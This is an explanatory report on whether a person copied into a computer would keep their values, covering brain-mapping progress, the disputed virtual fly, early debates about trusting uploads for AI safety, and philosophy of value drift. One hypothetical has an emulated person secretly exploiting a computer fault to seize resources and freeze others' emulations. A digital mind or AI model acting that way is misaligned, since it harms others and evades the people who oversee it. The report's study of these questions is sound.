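# Would a person copied into a computer keep their values? Emulation, loss of the body, and self-modification

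## What it would take to copy a person into a computer, and why their values matter

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, is a proposed way to reproduce a particular brain in software. The software would model the brain's cells and connections closely enough to behave as the brain would. Nobody has done this for a human, and the best models of worms and flies so far reproduce a few behaviours each. The proposal has drawn attention well outside neuroscience because an emulated person would presumably still think and want things, while whoever ran the computer could store, copy or speed up the program like any other. Some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested emulating people of good character, because others at least know what such people care about.

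That suggestion works only if the person's character survives the copying. A benevolent person has a lasting concern for the good of others and acts on it even when that requires sacrifice and nobody is looking. In this report, the original is the human whose brain was imaged under a microscope, and the transcribed person is the individual who would run on the computer. Would the transcribed person still care about what the original cared about, for its own sake, and still weigh it when choosing? No transcribed person exists, so all the evidence is by analogy.

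An emulation must do more than imitate a person well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. This statistical copy could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but the diary holds far too little information to determine what the diarist's brain was like. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the copy would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a statistical copy would presumably sound kind where the diarist wrote kindly, but its training would do very little to determine whether it was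 kind in situations the diarist never described.

### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the living brain's activity, using electrodes or fluorescent indicators that brighten when a neuron is active. They need these recordings because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each neuron drives the next. They use the recordings first to set the model's parameters and later to check the model's behavior.

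Mapping comes next, and it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one under an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows the branches of every cell across sections. People then correct its mistakes, which has been the slow and expensive part in mammal tissue. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry that helps determine how strong a connection is, such as which transmitter a synapse releases or which receptors receive it. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope, and it keeps the labels that mark particular molecules.

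Researchers then have to work out how each cell behaves. The simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its inputs, loses charge steadily, and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models, which need more computing power, simulate the ion channels along each branch of the cell. The model also needs rules for how synapses strengthen and weaken with use. Without them, an emulation might recognise an old friend but be unable to learn a new person's name. Fidelity, or how closely an emulation matches the original brain, therefore has to cover how that brain learns and changes as well as its state at the time of the scan.

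The running model also needs a body, either robotic or simulated. Programs must turn the model's neural activity into speech and movement, and turn light, sound and the body's chemical signals into neural activity.

Nobody knows how much of this detail is necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the brain's many signalling peptides among the things that might be essential, and they report disagreement over whether a brain without the rest of its body would be enough. If something were left out, a person's character might change even if their memory and speech survived. The survey deliberately doesn't address whether personality would be preserved.

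### Three changes that need not come together

A person who went through all this would undergo three changes, and arguments about uploading tend to run them together.

One change is the substrate, with computer hardware doing the work that cells did. In principle, this could be the only change. Engineers could run a faithful emulation inside a simulated body with every sense and hormone, and lock the files so that no one, including the copied person, could alter them.

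Another is the new body and its inputs. A destructive scan leaves the original body behind before the copy runs, whatever anyone prefers, so the only open question is how good the replacement is. But people can also lose many of the signals between brain and body without being copied into a computer, through paralysis or, for a few hours, in a dark and silent room.

Anyone with access to an emulation's files can also edit it, because the strength of every connection is stored as a number. That could include the copied person, if someone grants them access. Living people already adjust their brains with drugs and electrodes, but far more crudely. Editing differs from learning, in which experience changes the synapses of a good emulation just as it changes those of a brain.

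The evidence available depends on which of these changes is being considered. People have experienced forms of bodily loss and direct adjustment to the brain, and psychologists and neurologists have studied them. No one has experienced a change of substrate, so people can only reason from theory and look at how well models of small animals match the animals.

### What the fly showed

The match is closest in the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a wiring map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model made of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, in which they tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They stimulated the model's taste and touch neurons, watched which other neurons fired,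 and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, count 91% of the model's 164 predictions as correct. That is a striking result for such a simple model, and it suggests that wiring alone carries a good deal of information about function, at least in circuits for feeding and grooming.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure probably comes from the earlier model, which had no body and got the same score.

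Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published two days later, is much more modest. The team joined existing models of the fly's brain, visual system and body into a loop that exchanges signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. After the brain model runs, the program reads the activity of a small set of descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. Two of them steer, and another sets forward speed. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. Controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly then turn the commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect the body, and it calls the activity of the visual system "somewhat decorative".

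Outside scientists objected mostly to the word "uploaded". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, had warned the company against using it. The technical objection is that the impressive movement comes from the body model. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a living fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn a command like "go forward" into the motion of six legs, and that Eon's model contains none of them. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video.

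Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the point with an experiment. Her team attached a model of a nematode worm's 302-neuron wiring to a virtual fly's body, then used deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to train a network between the two until the fly walked. Reviewers of the preprint, *The digital sphinx*, thought the challenge to Eon well justified, but they wanted controls that the team had not run, such as a shuffled connectome, and one suggested that the worm's own rhythmic circuits might have helped. It is unclear how closely the experiment mirrors Eon's method. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas the company says it set the links by hand and trained the controllers by imitation. In either case, the ability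 to walk came from outside the brain model. Shiu told the magazine it was fair to say that Eon's simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

For a question about values, the gaps in the brain model matter more than the legs. Eon Systems concedes that internal state, learning and hormonal change are "largely missing". Hunger, arousal and mating state change how a real fly responds to the same sensory input, and they are the nearest things a fly has to motives. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, also asks whether the model carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual, and calls anything that does not "a generic model, not an upload". By that standard, nobody has yet tried to copy the features of an individual that matter for this question. The maps are improving, though. One that traces how the fly's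 whole nervous system interacts with its body appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

### What is missing for a human brain

The mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is between the fly's and the human's in size. The largest piece of it that has been densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The MICrONS consortium recorded activity in the living tissue before slicing it, so the data on structure and function come from the same animal. Researchers need such paired data to learn how to predict a cell's behaviour from its anatomy, but it is very rare. By January 2025, people had checked just over 1,700 of the long output fibres in that cubic millimetre.

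Costs are falling. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, recalls a 2023 estimate that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. He now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. It was removed during surgery on an epilepsy patient, and its data filled 1.4 petabytes. Software found roughly 16,000 cells in it. When the data came out, reviewers had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of them, spending more than three and a half hours on each. Storing a whole brain at fine resolution would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and scanning it within a decade at present speeds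 would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

Money might solve those problems of scale, but recording neural activity looks harder. One recent team recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once during brain surgery, for ten to twenty minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain is "permanently out of reach". Modellers would have to infer how each cell behaves from its structure, using rules learned in smaller animals, and they would have no full recording of the original brain to compare with the result. They would mostly have to talk to the transcribed person and watch how they behave. According to the survey, matching behaviour cannot by itself confirm that an emulation has the right underlying mechanisms. This limit matters especially for benevolence, which depends partly on what someone does when unobserved.

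In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at around a hundredth of natural speed, for about five minutes of simulated time. The team extrapolated the wiring from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, and gave each neuron perhaps a fifth or a tenth of its real number of synapses. One of the researchers supplied the scan, but nobody thinks the model is a copy of him.

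Schons expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar guess. The estimates are not independent, because an institute scientist was on the same survey.

### Whether to trust the first upload

People argued about the character of uploaded humans long before any of these maps existed. Much of the early argument took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, and was often rude.

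In March 1999, Billy Brown asked why anyone should worry about a human upload. He argued that the brain is a huge tangle of neural networks, so a lone upload could not improve itself much before others joined it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading voice on the dangers of AI, had written of the possibility of "some first-stage transhuman running amuck". In his reply, *>H: Upgrading*, Yudkowsky (1999) agreed that a brain would be hard to rework. But he doubted that others would join the first upload so soon, because it might live through days or even years in every second of clock time. He was still not much worried, because he expected that uploading would require a greater-than-human intelligence and so would not come before one.

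Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that William Calvin, whom he described as a neurologist, thought an uploaded person "would run into all kinds of problems". This second-hand remark is all he reported of Calvin's view. He then guessed that simulating neurons "down to the last decimal" would avoid the problems but use about a thousand times the necessary computing power, which suggests that he took Calvin to be worried about approximate copying rather than predicting madness.

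By July the argument was about whether uploaded people would keep their characters. A member who signed himself den Otter wanted a large group of people to upload simultaneously, so that no one of them could dominate. He reasoned that if they kept the key parts of their personalities, the altruists among them would protect everyone left behind, and if they changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, thought the second outcome much more likely. He wrote that human minds are messy and "NOT designed to tolerate architectural changes", that their risk of "destructive insanity" was far higher than that of a cleanly designed AI, and that he would trust such an AI more than himself.

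Neither den Otter nor Yudkowsky offered evidence, and none existed. Den Otter's either-or is still a fair statement of the problem, but Yudkowsky's reply is narrower than it sounds. He was talking about people who edit their own minds to become superhuman. His argument gives no reason to expect that a person copied into a computer and left unedited would go mad or turn cruel.

Anna Salamon made the opposite case years later in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk presenting joint work with Carl Shulman, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published. She argued that designed AI is dangerous because the space of possible values is enormous and most of it has no place for human beings. She called emulations "a relatively known quantity" by comparison. "They have our values," she told the audience, but a sentence later she added a "maybe" while showing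 a picture of marching soldiers. She also thought emulation could give researchers more time to make AI safe. If a project reached emulation four years ahead of its rivals, and its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people do, they would have four thousand years of working time.

She acknowledged that a world with emulations would not be stable, because emulated researchers could build designed AI faster than living ones can, and competition among emulations might erode human values. Research on emulation might also speed up brain-like AI. She warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast", which is close to what Yudkowsky had feared. She still thought the world's chances were probably better with emulation than without.

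The talk gives no argument that the values survive. Salamon defines an emulation as a copy so exact that it has the original's behaviour and goals, so "they have our values" is true by definition. It is a separate question whether engineers could build a copy that meets this definition, and whether that copy would still meet it after a few centuries of subjective time in an unfamiliar body.

Whether a copied person keeps their values matters because some hopes for making AI safer depend on it. Schons writes that he first took up emulation in the hope of passing human thought and behaviour to AI systems, which might then act more in line with human values. He has since become less sure, given how fast AI is moving. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines the hope of using emulations "to scale trusted human cognition during a critical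 period", meaning the years in which superhuman AI arrives. A few trustworthy people would run fast and perhaps in many copies, with more influence over events than any human has had. People would trust them because they are human and because others knew them before they were copied. If the process had changed what a person cares about, every copy of that person would have the same change.

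## What counts as having the same values

Someone who fears that a person copied into a computer would stop being good could be worried about several different losses. Suppose a nurse gives a third of her salary to a charity that protects children from malaria. Her patients' pain upsets her, and on night shifts she sits with the frightened ones. She wants children she will never meet to live, whether or not she ever hears of them. She also thinks that anyone with a secure income owes something to people without one, so she gives even in months when she would much rather spend the money on a holiday.

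Her tendency to be upset by pain is a disposition, a lasting tendency to feel or act in a certain way. The children's survival is one of her values, the things she cares about for their own sake and considers when making choices. Her rule about a third of her salary is a moral commitment, a principle she endorses and keeps to even when she is inclined to do otherwise. Her benevolence is the lasting concern for others that shows in how she acts.

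In most people these go together, but the nurse could lose one and keep the others. After ten years in intensive care, pain might no longer upset her, though she would still want the children to live and still donate. Or she might stop believing that she owes anyone anything. She would be as tender as before and would give when she received an appeal, but less regularly, and mostly to children whose photographs she had seen.

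It would be harder to notice if she lost the value and kept the rule. She would keep paying because she sticks to her rules, but she would not care whether the children live. One test would be to tell her that the charity had never delivered its bed nets. If she still valued the children's lives, she would be dismayed and look for a better charity. If only the rule were left, she might think that she had paid what she owed. Feeling can outlast the value too. She might still cry at the charity's films, but switch them off because crying is unpleasant. Her principles could also survive without her benevolence, as in some patients with brain injuries who know what is right but do not do it.

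By these definitions, the nurse who no longer gets upset by pain is still benevolent. Some people would say that kindness without feeling isn't kindness. That is partly a dispute about words, but it matters for emulation because a transcribed person with a poor simulated body might feel less than the original. This loss of feeling alone would not prove that the person had lost their values. Whether concern for others can last long without feeling is a separate, factual question.

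### Caring about people or needing them

The words "for their own sake" matter more for an emulation than in ordinary life. People value some things as ends and others only as means. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the example of utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total of benefits minus burdens and treat equality as "a mere means". They favour equal shares because, for example, an extra pound usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If that stopped being true, a utilitarian could stop favouring equal shares without changing their values.

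Suppose the nurse has a brother whom everyone thinks equally kind. He cooks for his neighbours and visits the old people on his street, but he does it because he cannot bear to be alone. As long as only people can provide company, he behaves much like his sister, and he may not know that their motives differ. If researchers copied him into a computer, where convincing company might be easy to simulate, he might never cook for or visit anyone again, even though the copying had preserved his values perfectly. His sister wants actual children to live, so simulated children getting better on a screen would not satisfy her in the same way.

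Many ordinary reasons for decency are like the brother's. People need help from others, want a good name and fear punishment, and a transcribed person might need less help or have less to fear. Anyone choosing whom to copy would therefore want to know which of a candidate's good qualities depend on such needs, but the candidate might not be able to tell them. The answer can also change, because people can come to value for its own sake something they first valued as a means. A man may befriend his neighbour to get the use of a boat, and years later care more about the neighbour than the boat.

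### Drift and growth

A change of values isn't always a loss. The nurse might come to care about animals after years of caring only about people, or she might win a promotion and come to care mainly about her house. Most people would probably call the first change growth and the second decline. But observers tend to judge a change by whether they like the result. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews research, describes a large online replication in which participants, liberal and conservative alike, thought a change reflected someone's "true self" more when it brought that person closer to the participants' own moral and political views. An observer who approved of a transcribed person's new values might well see nothing to worry about.

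In this report, value drift is a change of values that the person would not have endorsed beforehand on reflection, even if an observer would approve of it. "On reflection" means with time to think and with knowledge of both how the change would come about and where it would lead. The nurse might be glad to learn that she would come to care about animals through reading and keeping a few, but horrified to learn that she would reach the same view because a technician had altered some numbers in a file.

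A weakness of this test is that it judges every change by the earlier person's standards, even if those standards were bad. Parfit mentions the conversion of a pleasure-seeking Italian youth into St Francis. If the youth would have been appalled by his conversion, it counts as drift, however much good came of it. For a cruel person, drift might be the best outcome. The test makes more sense for someone who was copied because they were benevolent, but benevolent people have blind spots too, and outgrowing one could also count as drift.

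### Judging a change before living through it

A person may also be unable to judge a change in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences are transformative. *Transformative Experience*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this idea and the replies to it. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person could not have known what it was like without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit that some people say smells like dead rats. Someone who hears this still doesn't know what durian would taste like to them. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is having a child, which she thinks is transformative in both ways. Gaining or losing a sense may be too.

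Life as an emulation might well also do both. Nobody knows what it is like to live without a heartbeat, or to think fifty times faster than one's friends. If a life like that changed what the nurse cared about, she might not have been able to say beforehand whether she would endorse the change.

Several philosophers think Paul overstates the difficulty. Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can use an evening's babysitting to imagine being a parent. By the same reasoning, a candidate for emulation could learn something about it by spending some hours in a dark, silent room or talking to people who are paralysed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both replies are weakest for gaining or losing a sense, which is probably the closest of these cases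 to emulation.

Other people's reports might eventually help, but Moss has shown how they can mislead. In her example, half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, so someone who may decline one cannot apply the figure of one half to herself. Even if most of the first hundred transcribed people said that they had kept their values, the next candidate would not know which of their own traits might make them an exception. The first candidate would have no reports to consult. Anyone who reported that their values were intact would also be judging by the values they had after transcription.

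Even so, the problem matters less here than in the decisions Paul had in mind. Someone deciding whether to have a child wants to know what it would be like. The nurse only has to say which changes in her values she would accept, and she can decide much of that without having the experience. For example, she can say now that something would have gone wrong if she came out of the process indifferent to whether children live.

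It is hard to judge whether the transcribed nurse has kept her values when she has a reason for her new view. Suppose she spends years as one of twenty copies, watches the operators shut several of them down, and then says that a single death matters less than she used to think. She may have learned something the original had no way of knowing, or her new circumstances may have weakened the value and left her with a plausible rationalization. The original could not have said in advance which it would be.

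Pettigrew proposes making choices that will change a person's preferences by weighing and combining the preferences of their past, present and future selves. Paul objects that this treats future selves as though they were other people. The method would have a worse fault if used to detect drift in values, because a badly corrupted person's preferences would count in judging their own corruption.

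The encyclopedia's account of love suggests that changing a person in small steps, with their consent before each one, would not be enough to ensure that they keep their values. Having coffee with someone transforms nobody, and neither does the dinner that follows, yet after some decades together a person may have changed in ways they could not have imagined at the start. Each step may be acceptable to the person who took the last one, so the result should be compared with the original person.

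### Keeping one's values without being the same person

Whether the transcribed person would be the original is a different question. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has all his qualities but is a different person, since one of them could die while the other lived. He then imagines a scan that leaves the brain intact, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave with the original brain and DigiDave in the computer. It seems natural to say that BioDave is still Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see why DigiDave would be Dave if the scan had destroyed the original brain. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive such a scan, but says he would hesitate before having one.

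DigiDave would wake up with Dave's values if the emulation was good enough, whether or not he was the same person as Dave. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* makes a similar point about a dying patient whose mind spreads into artificial brain hemispheres and lives on there. It answers "Maybe. Yes, and also no" to whether the patient survives, but on some philosophical views what matters to him would persist, because the new minds would share his memories and preferences. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, thinks science might one day discover facts that bear on whether a copy is the same person, much as genetics gave people a new way to say who a child's father is. Anyone deciding whether to have their own brain scanned has good reason to care about that question, but it doesn't need to be answered to decide whether to trust DigiDave with power.

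People can also survive, in the ordinary sense, and lose their values. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, he wants her to regard the man he becomes as a corrupted successor. In middle age his ideals do fade, and he asks her to release him from the commitment. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel unable to do so, because she made her promise to the young man she married.

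Parfit distinguishes this case from that of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. Addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, whereas the Russian is of sound mind and has stopped caring. He is also an unusually clear example of value drift, because he considered the change in advance and took legal steps against it. In this section's terms he now has different values, but by ordinary standards he is still the same person, and he would own the estates if his wife gave in.

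Parfit held that the psychological connections between a person now and the same person later are a matter of degree, and are far weaker over forty years than over a month. Values can also survive by degrees. If the transcribed nurse gave a fifth of her income instead of a third, she would have kept much of what made the original benevolent, so a plain yes or no to whether a person's values survived would usually be too crude.

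### What people think would make someone different

The young Russian felt that losing his ideals would be the end of him, and surveys suggest that many people think similarly. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies in which Americans judged which losses or changes would most alter who a person is. In the first study, a man named Jim receives replacement brain tissue after a car accident in 2049. Each participant read one of five versions, in which Jim either came out unchanged or had lost one faculty, and then rated the statement that he was "still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

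When Jim was unchanged, the average answer was 2.3, so people mostly accepted that a man with new brain tissue was still himself. Losing the ability to recognise objects made no significant difference to the answer. Losing his memories or desires changed it significantly, and losing his moral conscience changed it most. Three of the other studies also compared moral traits with memories, desires and perception.

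| What people imagined | Respondents | Scale | Moral traits | Memories | Desires | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim loses one faculty | 148 | 1–7, disagreement that he is "still Jim" | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| A pill removes one trait | 209 | 0–100%, change in the person | 60.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 37.7 |
| A soul moves to a new body | 318 | 1–7, agreement that the trait goes with it | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
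| A friend has changed after 40 years | 79 | 0–100%, change in his "true self" | 62.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 29.7 |

In the remaining study, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89% of the pairs that included it, compassion in 78% and intelligence in 38%. Even the least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, was picked more often than the most popular non-moral one, creativity. Some memories and abilities mattered a great deal, mainly those that tie people to each other. Respondents thought that a pill that stopped someone recognising their family would change them by 69%, compared with 19% for one that stopped them recognising celebrities.

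The pattern seems robust. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the work, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful. It is less clear what the participants meant by their answers. *One—But Not the Same* reports that critics accuse these studies of confusing two senses of "same person", being the same individual and being similar. Urminsky and Bartels describe how someone can say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling any contradiction. The critics are probably right about much of the data, since a percentage of change makes more sense as a measure of similarity than of whether somebody still exists. *One—But Not the Same* also cites a 2015 study by Tobia, in which people were more willing to call someone the same person after a moral improvement than after a moral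 decline.

If the answers are about similarity, they show that people regard a change of morals as a bigger change in a person than a loss of memory. They do not show that a transcribed person's morals would change, or that losing the senses would leave them unchanged. The story about Jim also combines two losses that the nurse's case separates. In the version where Jim loses his conscience, he can no longer judge right from wrong and is incapable of "being moved by the suffering of others", so the answers cannot show which loss mattered to the participants. The pill study comes closer to separating the two, because it lists empathy for the suffering of others as its own trait. Respondents thought that losing it would change a person by 64%.

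### What would show that the values had survived

People could look for evidence in what a transcribed person says, how they behave from day to day, and what they do in situations the original never faced. Suppose that a year after the scan, the nurse tells a friend that the charity's letters don't move her and that she thinks she has stopped caring. Her bank records show that she still gives away a third of her income. Then she discovers a fault in the computer that runs her and exploits it to triple her own speed, which freezes several strangers' emulations for months. The strangers will never notice, and nobody will find out.

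Her payments suggest she has kept her values, despite what she says. But she may have lost only the feeling and mistaken that for the loss of the value, and the payments may be a habit, or a bank instruction she has never got round to cancelling. Her treatment of the strangers is better evidence about her benevolence, because no one was watching and habit could not have decided it. It shows at least a serious gap in her concern for others.

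The theft is much weaker evidence that copying changed her. The original never had the chance to take months from people who would not miss them, and she might have done the same. If so, the emulation preserved her values, including a weakness that nobody had discovered. To tell whether copying changed her, we would need to know what the original would have done, and a destructive scan leaves no original to compare. Someone could describe the situation to her before the scan and ask what she would do, but she would be guessing.

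## The argument that a faithful copy keeps its values

A destructive scan leaves nobody to compare the transcribed nurse with, so much of anyone's confidence in her would have to rest on an argument about how copying works. The argument has four premises:

1. The state and workings of a person's brain determine what that person values.
2. The emulation reproduces that state and those workings.
3. The emulation's body and surroundings disturb its values no more than ordinary life would have done.
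4. Nothing that happens afterwards rewrites those values.

If all of these are true, a transcribed person will be benevolent if the original was. Some feature of the nurse's brain makes her want children she will never meet to live. Engineers reproduce that feature, so she wakes up wanting the same thing. Her simulated body and new surroundings strain that wish no more than moving house or getting divorced would have. After that, nobody edits the wish and nothing else gradually weakens it.

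Even then, the nurse might not stay kind forever, because ordinary life changes people too. If she would have grown bitter by sixty without being scanned, a perfect emulation of her might well do the same. The argument can show only that copying her doesn't add to the risk that her values will change.

People who accept the conclusion differ over how strong it is. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum post about making AI safe, makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a typical emulation would care "at least a little bit" about its original, and would protect the original if it became powerful. The strong claim is that the two could want almost exactly the same things, which the author thinks is true of some people but not all. The author is confident of the weak claim but doesn't defend it, having never seen a solid argument against it. Most of the exceptions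 in the post involve mistreatment, which could happen even if the copying were perfect. Someone might torture the emulation, make it work constantly for no reward, or run it 10,000 times faster than everything around it "until it goes insane".

Caring about one's original also doesn't amount to benevolence, since an egoist's emulation might protect the egoist out of sentiment and care about nobody else. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, accepts that a faithful copy would have all the original's desires, and its author finds this alarming. Everybody has human desires, but people care much less about other people's desires than their own, which is why societies have locks and police. Stalin had human desires too, and the four premises, if true, would preserve his character as reliably as the nurse's. How reassuring the argument is therefore depends on who is copied.

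### The first minute and the 999,999th

In one online discussion of uploading, a defender of the argument said that someone who was altruistic before a faithful upload would surely still be altruistic in the first minute after waking. Their new surroundings would change them only if the same experiences would have changed the original. A critic accepted this but replied that the altruism might have faded by the 999,999th minute if altruism depends heavily on empathy and an upload finds it hard to relate to living people.

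That minute arrives after about 694 days, or in under 17 hours for an emulation running a thousand times faster than the clock.

Both of them could be right. For the nurse to be altruistic in her first minute, her brain must determine her values, the emulation must reproduce them, and her new body and surroundings must not overturn them at once. Whether something rewrites her values later doesn't affect that first minute.

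The first minute requires even less than that. A good emulation has to learn and change as the original brain would, but one minute is too short to show whether it does. An emulation that started in the right state but had the wrong rules for learning would behave well at first. The critic was thinking of a good copy changed by its circumstances, but a bad copy's flaws could also take two years to appear.

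The defender's remark about experiences is true of any faithful copy, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because living people change when their circumstances become strange enough. If the original nurse would have turned callous after two years without a body, an emulation that did the same would be an accurate copy of her.

### Are a person's values all in the brain?

Someone could believe minds are entirely physical and still deny that the brain alone determines a person's values. On some views, a self is a process that runs through brain, body and world. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), a philosophical critique of emulation, describes two theories of this kind. According to the embodied mind theory, moving about is part of thinking as well as a purpose of it. According to the extended mind theory, even a mobile phone can be part of its owner's mind.

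If something similar is true of values, the nurse's patience might consist partly of the slow routine of the night ward, the colleague who makes her tea at three, and the way her breathing settles when she sits down beside a bed. Copying only her brain would then capture only part of her patience.

A steady supply of cocaine may change what a person cares about, but it does so by changing the brain. The example is therefore consistent with the idea that the brain determines values, and it doesn't show that the same brain can have different values.

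A better example is an emulation that, like the nurse's brother, needed less from others and so might have less reason to be kind to them. Some people go further and say that a being that never felt hungry or tired would not want what humans want. It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Someone with a secure income already thinks little about rent, and might hardly notice if a bill for computing time replaced it. Hunger and tiredness may do more than rent to keep people sympathetic to one another, but engineers who thought so could simulate both.

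The general reply to the process view has the same form. If a self needs more than a brain, an emulation can include more than a brain. This is why Mandelbaum calls the embodied mind "not a deep obstacle" to emulation. He thinks the theory restricts the environment an emulation could live in, but not the hardware it could run on. He also thinks that adding some senses, some means of movement and a few objects to interact with would be easy compared with copying a whole brain.

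He is asking there whether an emulation could think at all, and he is probably right about that. Keeping a particular person's character might take a much better body. Even for a fly, Eon's team had to choose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect the body, and nobody was checking whether the fly's character stayed the same.

So the reply saves the premise about the brain by making the premise about body and surroundings more demanding. The surroundings would have to include every part of the process that had been helping to keep the nurse patient, and nobody has listed those parts. The best available evidence of how much of a body a person's character needs comes from people who have lost movement or sensation.

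Matching brains can also produce conflicting wishes. Suppose a gentler scan leaves the original nurse alive. She and the transcribed nurse both want to go home to the same husband. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls such values indexical, meaning they refer to the particular person who holds them. Its author, for example, wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them.

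The nurse's wish that the children live isn't about any particular person, so she and her copy could pursue it together. In this respect, benevolence should be easier to copy than ambition or romantic love. The copy would also keep the nurse's self-interest in a sense, but it would care about itself instead of her.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Most of Mandelbaum's paper is about whether the emulation would reproduce what matters in the brain. He mainly argues against the idea that a connectome would be enough. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, histamine and many neuropeptides. These chemicals can act as neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond to their inputs. A neuromodulator can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the nematode worm, neuromodulation affects every neuron and every synapse.

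The map also leaves out hormones, which reach the brain from the adrenal glands and sex organs. Mandelbaum cites research linking testosterone, cortisol and serotonin to aggression. He also points out that drugs can quickly make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections. Two people with identical wiring might therefore differ in how energetic they are or how easily they lose their temper. In his example, the connectome of a "dynamo" might produce a "sickly sloth" when run. The nurse's patience at four in the morning could easily depend on such chemistry.

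This is a strong case against relying on the wiring alone, but not all advocates of emulation propose that. Zanichelli and colleagues allow that hormones and signalling peptides might be essential. Mandelbaum replies that emulation seemed feasible only because engineers could ignore most of the detail. The finer the detail that matters, the more they have to measure, and if they must measure every molecule, he thinks the project will be hopeless for a long time. He may be right, but that is a reason to doubt that anyone will make a faithful copy soon, and it doesn't count against the claim that a faithful copy would keep its values.

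Slow changes are harder to capture than chemistry at a single moment. Over hours and days, neurons change their shape and the activity of their genes, which affects how they fire from one millisecond to the next. A scan of dead tissue can show at best how far these processes had gone by the time of the scan. Researchers would have to learn the rules governing them from other experiments, mostly on animals.

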